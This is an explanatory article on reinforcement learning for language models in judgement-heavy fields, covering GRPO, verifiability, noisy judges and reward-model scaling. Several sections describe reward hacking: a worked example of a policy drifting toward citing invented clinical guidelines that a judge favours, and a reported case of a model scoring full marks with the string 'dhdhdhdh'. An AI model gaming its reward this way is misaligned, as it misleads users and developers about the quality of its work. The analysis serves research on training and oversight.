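# Reinforcement learning without verifiers in judgement-heavy domains

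## How reinforcement learning uses a reward, and what a verifier supplies

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a computer system by scoring its attempts and making the better ones more likely. Engineers used it for games and robots long before they applied it to language models. Since late 2024 it has also been a main stage in training language models, especially those that reason at length about mathematics and programming problems before answering.

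In mathematics and programming, a program can score a model's work quickly and almost without error by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. No such program exists for a doctor's advice, a legal opinion, a courteous lane change or the choice of a research question, so the score has to come from people, other models, written criteria or later events. How well reinforcement learning works with such scores is largely an empirical question, and understanding how training uses a score makes the experiments easier to follow.

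### From a score to a change in behaviour

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer or action. An attempt, which papers often call a rollout, is one complete answer or episode, such as a drive, and the reward is the number the attempt receives. Nathan Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a loop of three steps: sample several answers to many questions, adjust the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely, then return to the same questions and repeat.

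The size of each adjustment depends on how good an attempt was by the policy's own current standard. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates that standard with a second model, usually about as large as the policy itself. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second model. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the standard. Each attempt then has an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

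advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a competition problem and gets two right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The variance of right-or-wrong rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct attempts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses this formula to pick out informative prompts. Here the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones, weighting each attempt by its advantage. A correct attempt's advantage would be about +2.65 if only one of the eight had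 succeeded and about +0.38 if seven had, so each success has a larger effect when successes are rare.

Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. The first is a clip on how far one update can raise or lower a probability. At a common setting, the algorithm stops raising an action's probability once it has gone from 1% to 1.2%. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a reference copy, usually the starting model. Shao and colleagues used both. Later systems for mathematics reduced or removed the KL penalty.

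In the basic version, every word of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a muddled step, training reinforces that step along with the rest, and can separate it from the good steps only over many attempts. This is tolerable for a page of algebra, but it is a bigger problem for a forty-minute drive or a long consultation, where hundreds of separate decisions share a single reward given at the end.

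Dividing by the standard deviation also matters outside mathematics, because it lets a slight preference between nearly equal answers change the policy as much as the difference between a right proof and a wrong one. Suppose a judge marks the eight attempts out of ten and gives six of them a 6 and two of them a 7. The mean is 6.25, the standard deviation is again 0.433, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. A judge who gives every attempt two marks too many does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. GRPO needs a reward that separates the better attempts at a prompt from the worse ones, but the scores don't have to be right in absolute terms.

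A group with identical scores therefore gives no learning signal. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to issue commands to outside software and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no learning signal. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, kept sampling until every group in a batch held both successes and failures. Adding this rule raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. They added it last, after several other changes, so the rule might not produce the same gain on its own. Other researchers try to learn from the uniform groups. The comparison in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) includes one such method, which weights the words of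 a failed attempt by the policy's own uncertainty about them. On two small models, it gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points over a GRPO baseline.

This affects hard problems most. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two-thirds of groups. With 64 attempts, the number Shao and colleagues used, it will fail them all in about 4% of groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that combining a fixed group size with the discarding of uniform groups biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. If the policy never solves a problem, even an exact right-or-wrong check cannot help it.

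A graded score can help when a right-or-wrong reward would give every attempt in a group the same score, because it can distinguish a poor attempt from a hopeless one. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) combined automatic measures of retrieval with criteria from subject experts to train a system that searches financial documents. Scores differed within 44% of groups under this graded reward, compared with 6.5% under a right-or-wrong reward. Random scores would also differ within groups, so the percentage alone is weak evidence that the graded scores were accurate. However, the trained system also found relevant documents more often, by up to 6% on one measure, which suggests that at least some of the added differences in score reflected real differences in quality.

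### Copying instead of scoring

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, which trains the policy to copy recorded human behaviour without a reward. Shao and colleagues describe both with one formula, in which training adjusts the probability of a piece of text according to a weight. In imitation learning, people choose the text and the weight is always 1. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the policy generates the text and the weight depends on the reward. Because the weight can be negative, GRPO can also make the policy less likely to repeat its own poor outputs, while imitation learning trains it only on good examples.

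DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued in *DeepSeek-R1* that human examples limit how well a model that imitates them can perform, and that they often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into the answer. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with no imitation stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average of the human competitors. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so the company put imitation stages back in for the released version, DeepSeek-R1.

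Imitation is still attractive in medicine, law and driving because it needs no score, and hospitals, courts and car fleets already hold records of competent people at work. For tasks without a dependable reward, DeepSeek-AI fell back on examples from human annotators, with only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Where the reward can come from

A verifier is a program or rule that checks an attempt against an agreed standard of correctness. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to sum the primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0, regardless of how the policy reached it. For a programming task, it runs the code on inputs with known outputs. Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert recalls that they first considered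 naming it after "ground truth", but a programming task can have many correct solutions that all pass the test, with no single true one to compare against.

Even in mathematics, someone has to build the verifier. Answers can be fractions, roots or formulas, which a program can misread. Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. A very simple program can mark the resulting 17,000 problems.

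There is no such key when a woman asks whether she may take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A verifier could confirm that the answer mentions an interaction listed in a drug database, but not much else. A human rater, ideally a physician, could read the eight attempts and rank them. A reward model, trained on many such comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, could then score new attempts without the rater. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade the attempts. It can give each attempt an overall mark, or it can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for this prompt ("warns about the kidneys", "tells her to ask a pharmacist"), and mark each criterion as met or not met. If an expert has written a good reply in advance, the reward can measure how closely an attempt agrees with that reference answer. The reward could also depend on a delayed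 real-world outcome, in this case whether her blood pressure stays under control.

GRPO can use a reward from any of these sources. Shao and colleagues, who invented it for mathematics, used a reward model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of how researchers check the work of robots, observes that the source of a judgement determines its price, how often it can be obtained during training, and how strong the score is as evidence. The main run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than five million attempts. A physician who spent five minutes on each attempt would need over two hundred working years to grade them. Models are appealing as graders because they cost far less per grade, though they are not free.

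Model judges save money but may be less reliable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) collects studies showing that single model judges tend to favour answers in a certain position or of a certain length, and that their marks vary from run to run. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics narrow the judge's task but still need a judge, so the reward still depends strongly on how good the judge is.

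The labels can also mislead readers about whose judgement a reward reflects. DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to capture human preferences on general requests. An earlier language model supplied the preferences, judging each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. By contrast, it had trained for thousands of steps with answer keys and test suites.

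### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this contrast into a general rule. How easy it is to train AI on a task, he wrote, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will in time solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He broke verifiability down into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
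- Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. For some other tasks, checking an answer takes longer than proposing one. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, for example, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

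Wei also observed that people can improve the asymmetry between solving and checking by doing work in advance. Checking an answer to a competition problem from scratch may be as hard as solving the problem, but it is trivial with an answer key. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but a good test suite checks it in seconds. Someone still has to prepare the key or the tests before training begins, but only once per problem, and they can then be used to check sixteen or sixty-four attempts at a time. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that carry their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that can be checked only by someone with privileged information, such as an answer key. A model trained on the second kind has no key when it meets a new problem in use.

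The law is a heuristic, and "proportional" is a figure of speech, because neither "ease of training" nor "verifiability" has a unit and nobody has plotted one against the other. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his inference, because a collection of almost entirely checkable tasks cannot show what happens with other tasks. The law also omits the policy's starting point, which the all-wrong groups show to be decisive. In one respect, the law is stricter than the algorithm requires, since GRPO can learn from a reliable ranking of attempts even when no one could say what the perfect answer would be.

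As a checklist, though, the five properties are useful. Applied to four tasks, they give roughly this picture:

| | Competition problem with an answer key | Answer to a patient's question | Drive across town | Research idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | On doses and known interactions; less so on tone or how much to say | On collisions and arrival; not on courtesy | Seldom when someone proposes it |
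| Fast | Under a second | Minutes for a physician; weeks or months for the outcome | As long as the drive, less in a simulator | Months or years |
| Scalable | Yes | Only with models as graders | In simulation, yes; on the road, one car per drive | Hardly; each idea needs its own study |
| Low noise | Nearly exact | Physicians differ, and patients recover or worsen for other reasons | Crashes are so rare that one safe drive proves little | The result also depends on skill and luck in carrying it out |
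| Continuous | No, right or wrong | Yes, if graders give partial credit | Yes for time, distance and smoothness | Only through opinion, or later influence |

The competition problem lacks the fifth property, but training on it still works very well. Wei explains that averaging many right-or-wrong results gives a continuous score. Some properties evidently matter more than others, but the list gives no weights.

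### Verifiability as a matter of degree

Often only part of a task can be checked. After a drive, an engineer can use the sensor log to check whether the car hit anything, whether it ran a red light and when it arrived. The log isn't enough to determine whether the car gave a cyclist a comfortable margin or was considerate to a bus trying to pull out, and two careful drivers may disagree about both. A reward based on collisions and arrival times is therefore a proxy reward, because it measures exactly only part of what people want from a driver. Training raises that reward, and other aspects of good driving improve only to the extent that they are correlated with it.

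The checkable part of a task can be smaller than it looks, even when the question is as simple as whether a computer agent ordered the right item from a website. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* tested automatic checkers on tasks of this kind. Two established checkers had false positive rates (failed attempts accepted as successes) of at least 45% and at least 22%. The paper's new checker (2026) brought the rate close to zero and agreed with human graders as often as they agreed with one another. The graders did not always agree, however, which limits what "correct" can mean for these tasks.

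The set of tasks that a verifier can check can also grow. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model should draft legal analyses while a formal verifier accepts or rejects each step, as already happens with machine-written proofs in mathematics. This analogy between law and mathematics holds better for some parts of law than for others. A filing deadline or a tax threshold is easy to translate into formal rules, but whether somebody took "reasonable care" can't be translated until a person has decided what counts as reasonable in the case at hand, which is most of the legal analysis.

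Papers on the subject usually speak of "non-verifiable" domains. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines these as domains where nobody can validate the quality of a response directly against ground truth. That definition treats verifiability as all or nothing, but in most professions it is a matter of degree, so the looser term "judgement-heavy" fits them better. A judgement-heavy domain is a field where competent people disagree about quality, or where the outcome that would settle the matter comes late or rarely.

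The two parts of the definition call for different remedies. Late or rare outcomes can be dealt with given enough time and data. A single trip can't show which of two driving policies is safer, but crash records over enough miles will. More data doesn't resolve disagreement, such as over how long a considerate driver should hold up the traffic behind to let a stranger out of a side road. Anyone who writes a reward for that has to choose whose answer to use.

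## Theory: what random and systematic errors do to learning

Suppose every attempt counts as either good or bad, but the judge scoring the attempts sometimes makes mistakes. In mathematical models of this setting, random mistakes mostly slow training, provided the judge does better than chance. Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more harm, because the policy can learn the pattern.

### Information per attempt

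One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A right-or-wrong reward answers a question of this kind, so it carries at most one bit, and it carries less when the answer is easy to guess. For a policy that succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the average is

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed, but about 0.08 bits when 1% succeed, because 99% of the rewards then only confirm an expected failure.

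Random errors reduce the information further. Take a judge who gives the wrong verdict on 20% of attempts, regardless of whether they are good or bad. At even odds, each verdict now carries about 0.28 bits about the true quality of the attempt, so training needs about 3.6 times as many attempts to receive the same information. The penalty grows as success becomes rarer:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Bits per attempt, exact judge | Bits per attempt, 20% random errors | Attempts needed for the same information |
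|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 3.6 times as many |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 4.5 times as many |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.012 | 6.8 times as many |

In the last row, the judge approves about 21% of attempts, and only 1 in 26 of those is good. A judge accurate enough for an easy task may therefore be of little use on a hard one.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the one-bit limit to argue that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train language models. He compares it with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. The model can learn up to 16 bits from each token early in pre-training, and about 3 bits later, when it can already guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write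 more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single right-or-wrong reward, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt could take a million tokens.

Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. The bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. Ord hypothesises that the shortage of information affects the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. For example, game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning became superhuman at Go without being able to play noughts and crosses.

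Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at Tesla and OpenAI, made a related criticism to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his example, three of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, and training reinforces every step of those three, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review their solution and decide which parts had helped. Karpathy objects both to how few bits of feedback arrive and to how crudely the algorithm spreads them over the attempt. Even so, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he considers reinforcement learning an improvement on imitation and expects its use to keep growing.

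A finer score would carry more information. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The gain may be small even with a detailed rubric. Ten criteria, each met or not met, could carry ten bits if they were independent, but GRPO uses only their total. With equal weights, the total has eleven possible values and carries at most about 3.5 bits. Scoring each step of an attempt would also help, but an answer key covers only the last step. Someone or something has to judge the others, which introduces new errors.

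Where a program does the checking, developers can make up for a low yield of information per attempt with more attempts, so neither argument shows that reinforcement learning must fail there. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is also inefficient because a model needs much more computing to write text than to read it. Extra attempts require only more computing when the verifier is a program, but a human grader also has to spend time on each one. At even odds of success, a physician grading DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts without errors would need just over two hundred working years. With random errors on a fifth of the grades, supplying the same information would take about eight hundred. The inefficiency is therefore most serious in fields where people have to do the judging.

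Counting bits ignores the direction of a judge's errors, which matters to learning as well as their number. A judge who is wrong 80% of the time supplies exactly as much information as one who is wrong 20% of the time, since anyone who knew about the errors could reverse the verdicts. Training reinforces whatever scores well without making that correction.

### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

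*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) works out which direction learning takes under GRPO. Its model describes the judge by a true-positive rate, the share of good answers the judge accepts, and a false-positive rate, the share of bad answers the judge accepts. The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is J, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who accepts good and bad answers equally often, and negative for one who accepts bad answers more often.

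We track b, the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are bad. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, good answers score J higher than bad ones on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every score, which doesn't change this difference, and then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, s. A good answer's average advantage is therefore J ÷ s higher than a bad answer's.

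The next step is to turn this gap into a change in the policy. An update works by contrasting good answers with bad ones, and it has little to contrast when nearly all the answers are of one kind. This contributes a factor of b(1 − b), which is largest when b is one half. The same factor enters a second time because training adjusts an internal score that the model converts into a probability, and a given change in that score moves the probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Together these give

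rate of change of b = −η × (J ÷ s) × b²(1 − b)²

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of each training step. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever the policy produces both kinds of answer. If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls. If J is below zero, it rises, and at exactly zero it has no tendency to move either way.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. J, the difference between those two rates, is 0.6. The mean score is also 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so good answers have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.49, or about +0.61, and bad ones about −0.61. A perfect judge would give +1 and −1, so the policy improves at about 61% of the speed it would with that judge.

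A second judge accepts 60% of good answers and 70% of bad ones, so J is −0.1. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.48. Good answers have an average advantage of about −0.10 and bad ones about +0.10, so the policy gets worse the longer it trains, at about a tenth of the speed at which a perfect judge would improve it.

Accuracy alone would not reliably reveal the problem. On a policy that is right 90% of the time, the second judge gives the correct verdict on 57% of answers, which is better than chance. A judge that accepted everything would be correct on 90%, but its J would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from its scores. Researchers therefore have to measure the two acceptance rates separately, on answers whose quality is known. Rad and colleagues advise doing this early, because more computing cannot fix a run in which J is zero or negative.

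Where J is positive, they describe noise as affecting "rate, not fate". The policy ends in the same place but takes longer to get there, roughly twice as long when J is 0.5. Late in training, this rule of thumb underestimates the delay if the judge rejects some good answers. If the judge never rejects good answers, s shrinks as bad answers become rare, and dividing by s magnifies the few remaining failures. False negatives stop s from shrinking, so in the model the share of bad answers falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². Late in training, cutting that share to a tenth then multiplies total training time by ten, compared with about three when there are no false negatives.

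Early in training on a hard task, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. Suppose only 10% of answers are good. One judge rejects 40% of good answers and accepts no bad ones, while another accepts every good answer and 40% of the bad ones. Both have a J of 0.6, but under the equation, learning is about twice as fast with the strict judge, because most of the answers that the lenient judge accepts are bad. The advantage would be smaller in practice because the equation assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, about six groups in ten would contain no answer that the strict judge accepted and would therefore give no signal.

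In the model, GRPO also favours whichever of several equally correct answers was most likely at the start, and in the long run that answer displaces the others, even with a perfect judge. This hardly matters in arithmetic, but in medicine or law, training could turn a policy that produces several reasonable approaches into one that produces only the most common.

A KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, makes both outcomes less extreme. When J is positive, the share of bad answers settles below its starting value instead of falling to zero. When J is negative, it settles above that value instead of rising to 100%. The penalty limits the damage from a misleading judge but cannot make the judge's scores informative. Rad and colleagues also tested the threshold by artificially corrupting the scores on programming tasks, and accuracy did fall when J was slightly negative.

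### Random and exploitable errors

The analysis above assumes that a judge's errors are random, so that every bad answer has the same chance of being accepted and that chance stays the same throughout training. Real judges are rarely like this. A model judge that accepts 30% of bad answers overall may accept almost all bad answers of one kind and few of the others.

An error is random if nothing about the attempt predicts it. Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so they tend to cancel out over many attempts. An error is exploitable if it depends on a feature that the policy can produce more often, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation. Having the same judge regrade the attempt will not remove the error, because the feature is still there.

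Under GRPO, a policy can exploit a systematic error only if the error distinguishes between attempts at the same prompt, because GRPO compares only those attempts. A judge who marks down all answers to questions about kidneys equally therefore does no harm.

A small calculation shows how an exploitable error can undo a good judge. Return to the patient asking about ibuprofen, and suppose that half of the policy's answers are good, 45% are bad in ordinary ways and 5% are bad but cite an invented clinical guideline. The judge accepts 90% of the good answers, about 22% of the ordinary bad ones and all of those with an invented guideline. Overall it accepts 30% of bad answers, so J is 0.6, the same as for the first judge above. Now let each kind of answer become more or less common according to how its acceptance rate compares with the average, which is how Rad and colleagues model GRPO with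 a KL term that keeps each step small:

| Stage of training | Good | Ordinary bad | Invented guideline | Bad answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% | 5% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Best point | 84% | 2% | 14% | 90% | 0 |
| Later | 50% | almost none | 50% | almost 100% | −0.1 |

At first the policy improves a lot, because ordinary bad answers disappear quickly. But answers with an invented guideline score even higher than good ones, so they make up more and more of the bad answers that remain. This raises the judge's false-positive rate from 30% to 90%, even though the judge has not changed. Quality peaks when J reaches zero and then declines, while the average score keeps rising. If training continued, all answers would eventually contain an invented guideline.

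The numbers are made up, and real policies can produce far more than three kinds of answer. But the example shows that "rate, not fate" leaves out the possibility that error rates drift as the policy changes. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. They kept the rates fixed in their experiments and left drift to future work. A J measured before training describes the judge's performance on the starting policy's answers, but the policy soon writes different ones as it trains.

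Rechecking J during training is affordable even where experts are expensive. With 200 good and 200 bad answers, and acceptance rates like those of the first judge, the estimate of J would have a margin of error of about 0.08. The answers must come from the current policy, though, and the experts must be able to recognize an invented guideline.

Karpathy described an extreme case to Patel. A model judge was grading solutions to mathematics problems during training when the reward suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full marks. Developers can add such a string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses, and Karpathy was not certain that repeating this would ever make them hard enough to find. He estimated that training against a model judge works for perhaps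 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

That estimate is too pessimistic as a general rule. DeepSeek-AI trained on preference rewards for 400 steps and stopped there for fear of reward hacking. Both accounts indicate that a judge eventually stops being a useful source of reward, but they differ on how soon. These equations don't give the rate at which policies find a judge's weaknesses, so it has to be measured in experiments.

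### How much preference data can buy

One response to an unreliable reward model is to train it on more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much this can achieve. They proved that the gain in true quality over the starting policy can be no larger than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible responses, so the formula gives the gain in units of that spread. M is the number of comparisons in which someone judged which of two responses was better. K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that training may reach. p now stands for the chance that any given response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt, which measures how useful comparisons made for some prompts are for others. The logarithm is natural, and "min"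 means the smaller of the two quantities.

The proof uses the fact that the best of n random draws from a bell curve is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log n) above the mean. This average gap grows very slowly with n, from about 3.2σ for a thousand draws to about 4.9σ for a million.

The limit from data follows almost directly from this fact. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gives average quality. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM draws. The 1 inside the logarithm is there because the policy can also choose an average response.

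Capping the new policy's divergence from the starting policy gives a limit of similar form. The starting policy's choices don't depend on which responses are good, so they have average quality. The new policy can only do better by shifting probability towards better responses. A standard inequality from information theory shows that a shift with divergence K can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this over t gives a limit of σ√(2K). Allowing a divergence of K is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of e^K draws.

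For example, if p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is about 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4σ with 1,000,000. A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by 38%. Raising it by another 1.5σ, to about 6.9σ, would take about nine billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get reasonably close to the ceiling. Their method selects about √(2M) responses, compares every pair and uses the ranking to choose. A thousand comparisons are enough to rank 44 responses, and the best of 44 is on average about 2.2σ above the mean. A million comparisons can rank 1,414 responses, the best of which is about 3.3σ above it. Noisy comparisons lower these gains, but if the noise is random, the gains still depend on M in the same mathematical form. With enough comparisons per response, better responses still win more often.

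The formula also suggests that the best amount of training, measured by the divergence K, grows with log(pM). Stopping earlier leaves some of the data's value unused, and training further risks optimising for the reward model's errors. This fits a curve that Gao and colleagues measured in 2023, in which true quality first rose with the square root of K and then levelled off or fell.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues replaced human raters with a reference judge, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It compared up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on these comparisons and used them to select responses to 128 new prompts, which the reference judge then scored. With error-free comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) in the best gain achieved. When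 they added random errors that reversed about a third of the comparisons, the curve explained about 95% to 96%.

This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply. For the smallest reward model with error-free comparisons, growth in proportion to M accounted for only 57% of the variation, and growth in proportion to √M for 80%. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a curve based on log M, without the square root, fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%). Each fitted curve had two free constants, so the test covered the shape of the growth, not the height of the ceiling. The researchers also picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 existing responses, or gave more weight to those with higher scores, rather than training a policy. A policy under training can write responses that none of those samples contained, and exploitable errors are likely to be more common among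 those responses.

The theory's main assumption is that the true qualities of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve, so learning about one response reveals nothing about another, however similar they are. Real reward models do generalise. From a few hundred comparisons, one might learn that good answers about ibuprofen mention the kidneys, and apply that to answers nobody has compared. In this respect the formula may underestimate how much a comparison teaches. Generalisation can also produce exploitable errors, such as favouring any mention of kidneys.

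Assuming a bell curve gives unrealistic results near the top of a bounded scale. Suppose the starting policy's answers average 50 marks out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The formula then gives a ceiling of 89 marks with a thousand comparisons and an impossible 104 with a million. Where quality has a natural maximum, the gains must flatten out sooner than the formula suggests. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences, actual policy training, comparisons collected during training and other distributions of quality to future work.

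### Proxies that cannot be hacked

An alternative to measuring and limiting errors would be to find a proxy reward that is safe however strongly a policy is optimized for it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. With an unhackable proxy, no change to the policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

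Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It leaves out the kitchen, but no choice of rooms that is worse for the owner scores higher. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving things out of a reward is harmless here only if together they matter no more than any single thing that stays in. A driving reward based on collisions and arrival times would fail that test if courtesy and comfort together mattered more than a minute's delay.

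The robot has only eight possible choices, since each room is either cleaned or not. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the number of policies is finite, and at least two of them behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. But a language model assigns probabilities to its answers, and training can adjust these by any amount, so the number of possible policies is infinite. Across the full range of these policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score, which provides no training signal.

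This happens because average reward depends linearly on how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If every policy is a point on a map, each reward is a uniform slope across it. Unless two rewards slope in exactly the same direction, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Ruling out poor policies does not prevent this, because even a small region around the best policy contains such changes.

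The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it shows only that a harmful step exists, and training may never take it. Its definition of hackability also includes cases that nobody would worry about. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change. That policy would do badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, but the robot is very unlikely to discover it while learning to wash dishes. Most importantly, the theorem also applies to verifiers. A test suite that misses one kind of bug is hackable, yet training on test suites has worked well. Hackability in this sense therefore cannot explain why models are easier to train in programming than in medicine. The difference depends on how soon a policy finds the harmful steps and how much harm they do.

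*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what a developer needs to know. It requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In the example of the invented guidelines, this happens only when the share of good answers drops below its original 50%. A fall from 84% to 60% would not count, although a developer who stopped training at 60% would have lost much of the improvement.

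This standard is less strict, so rewards can meet it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a faulty reward with feedback. It proves that the best policy for the corrected reward is at least as good as the reference policy, but not that it is better.

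## Experiments that corrupt an exact reward on purpose

Researchers can study unreliable rewards under controlled conditions using mathematics and programming tasks, which come with answer keys or tests. They take a task with a dependable verifier, reverse some of its verdicts, train a policy on the corrupted scores, and then test the policy with the original verifier. They also train a second copy of the policy on clean scores as a baseline. The difference between the two copies' test results measures how much the errors hurt performance.

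### Reversing verdicts at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, applied this design to MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, on 374 exercises. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. For a randomly chosen share of groups, they reversed every test result, counting passes as failures and vice versa. They made a new random choice each time an exercise came up again.

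On 90 held-out exercises, the model scored 0.487 out of 1 before training and 0.890 after training on clean rewards. With 5% to 20% of groups reversed, it ended within 1 percentage point of the clean result. It lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and its score dropped substantially at 40% and above. Each result averages three to six runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed 1 point. Even a 3-point loss would be small compared with the 40 points that training added.

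Much of this tolerance follows from how GRPO computes advantages. Reversing every score in a group flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If 20% of groups are reversed, the other 80% still push the policy in the right direction, so the average push is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60% of its strength without noise. It falls to 40% at a noise rate of 30%, and to zero at 50%.

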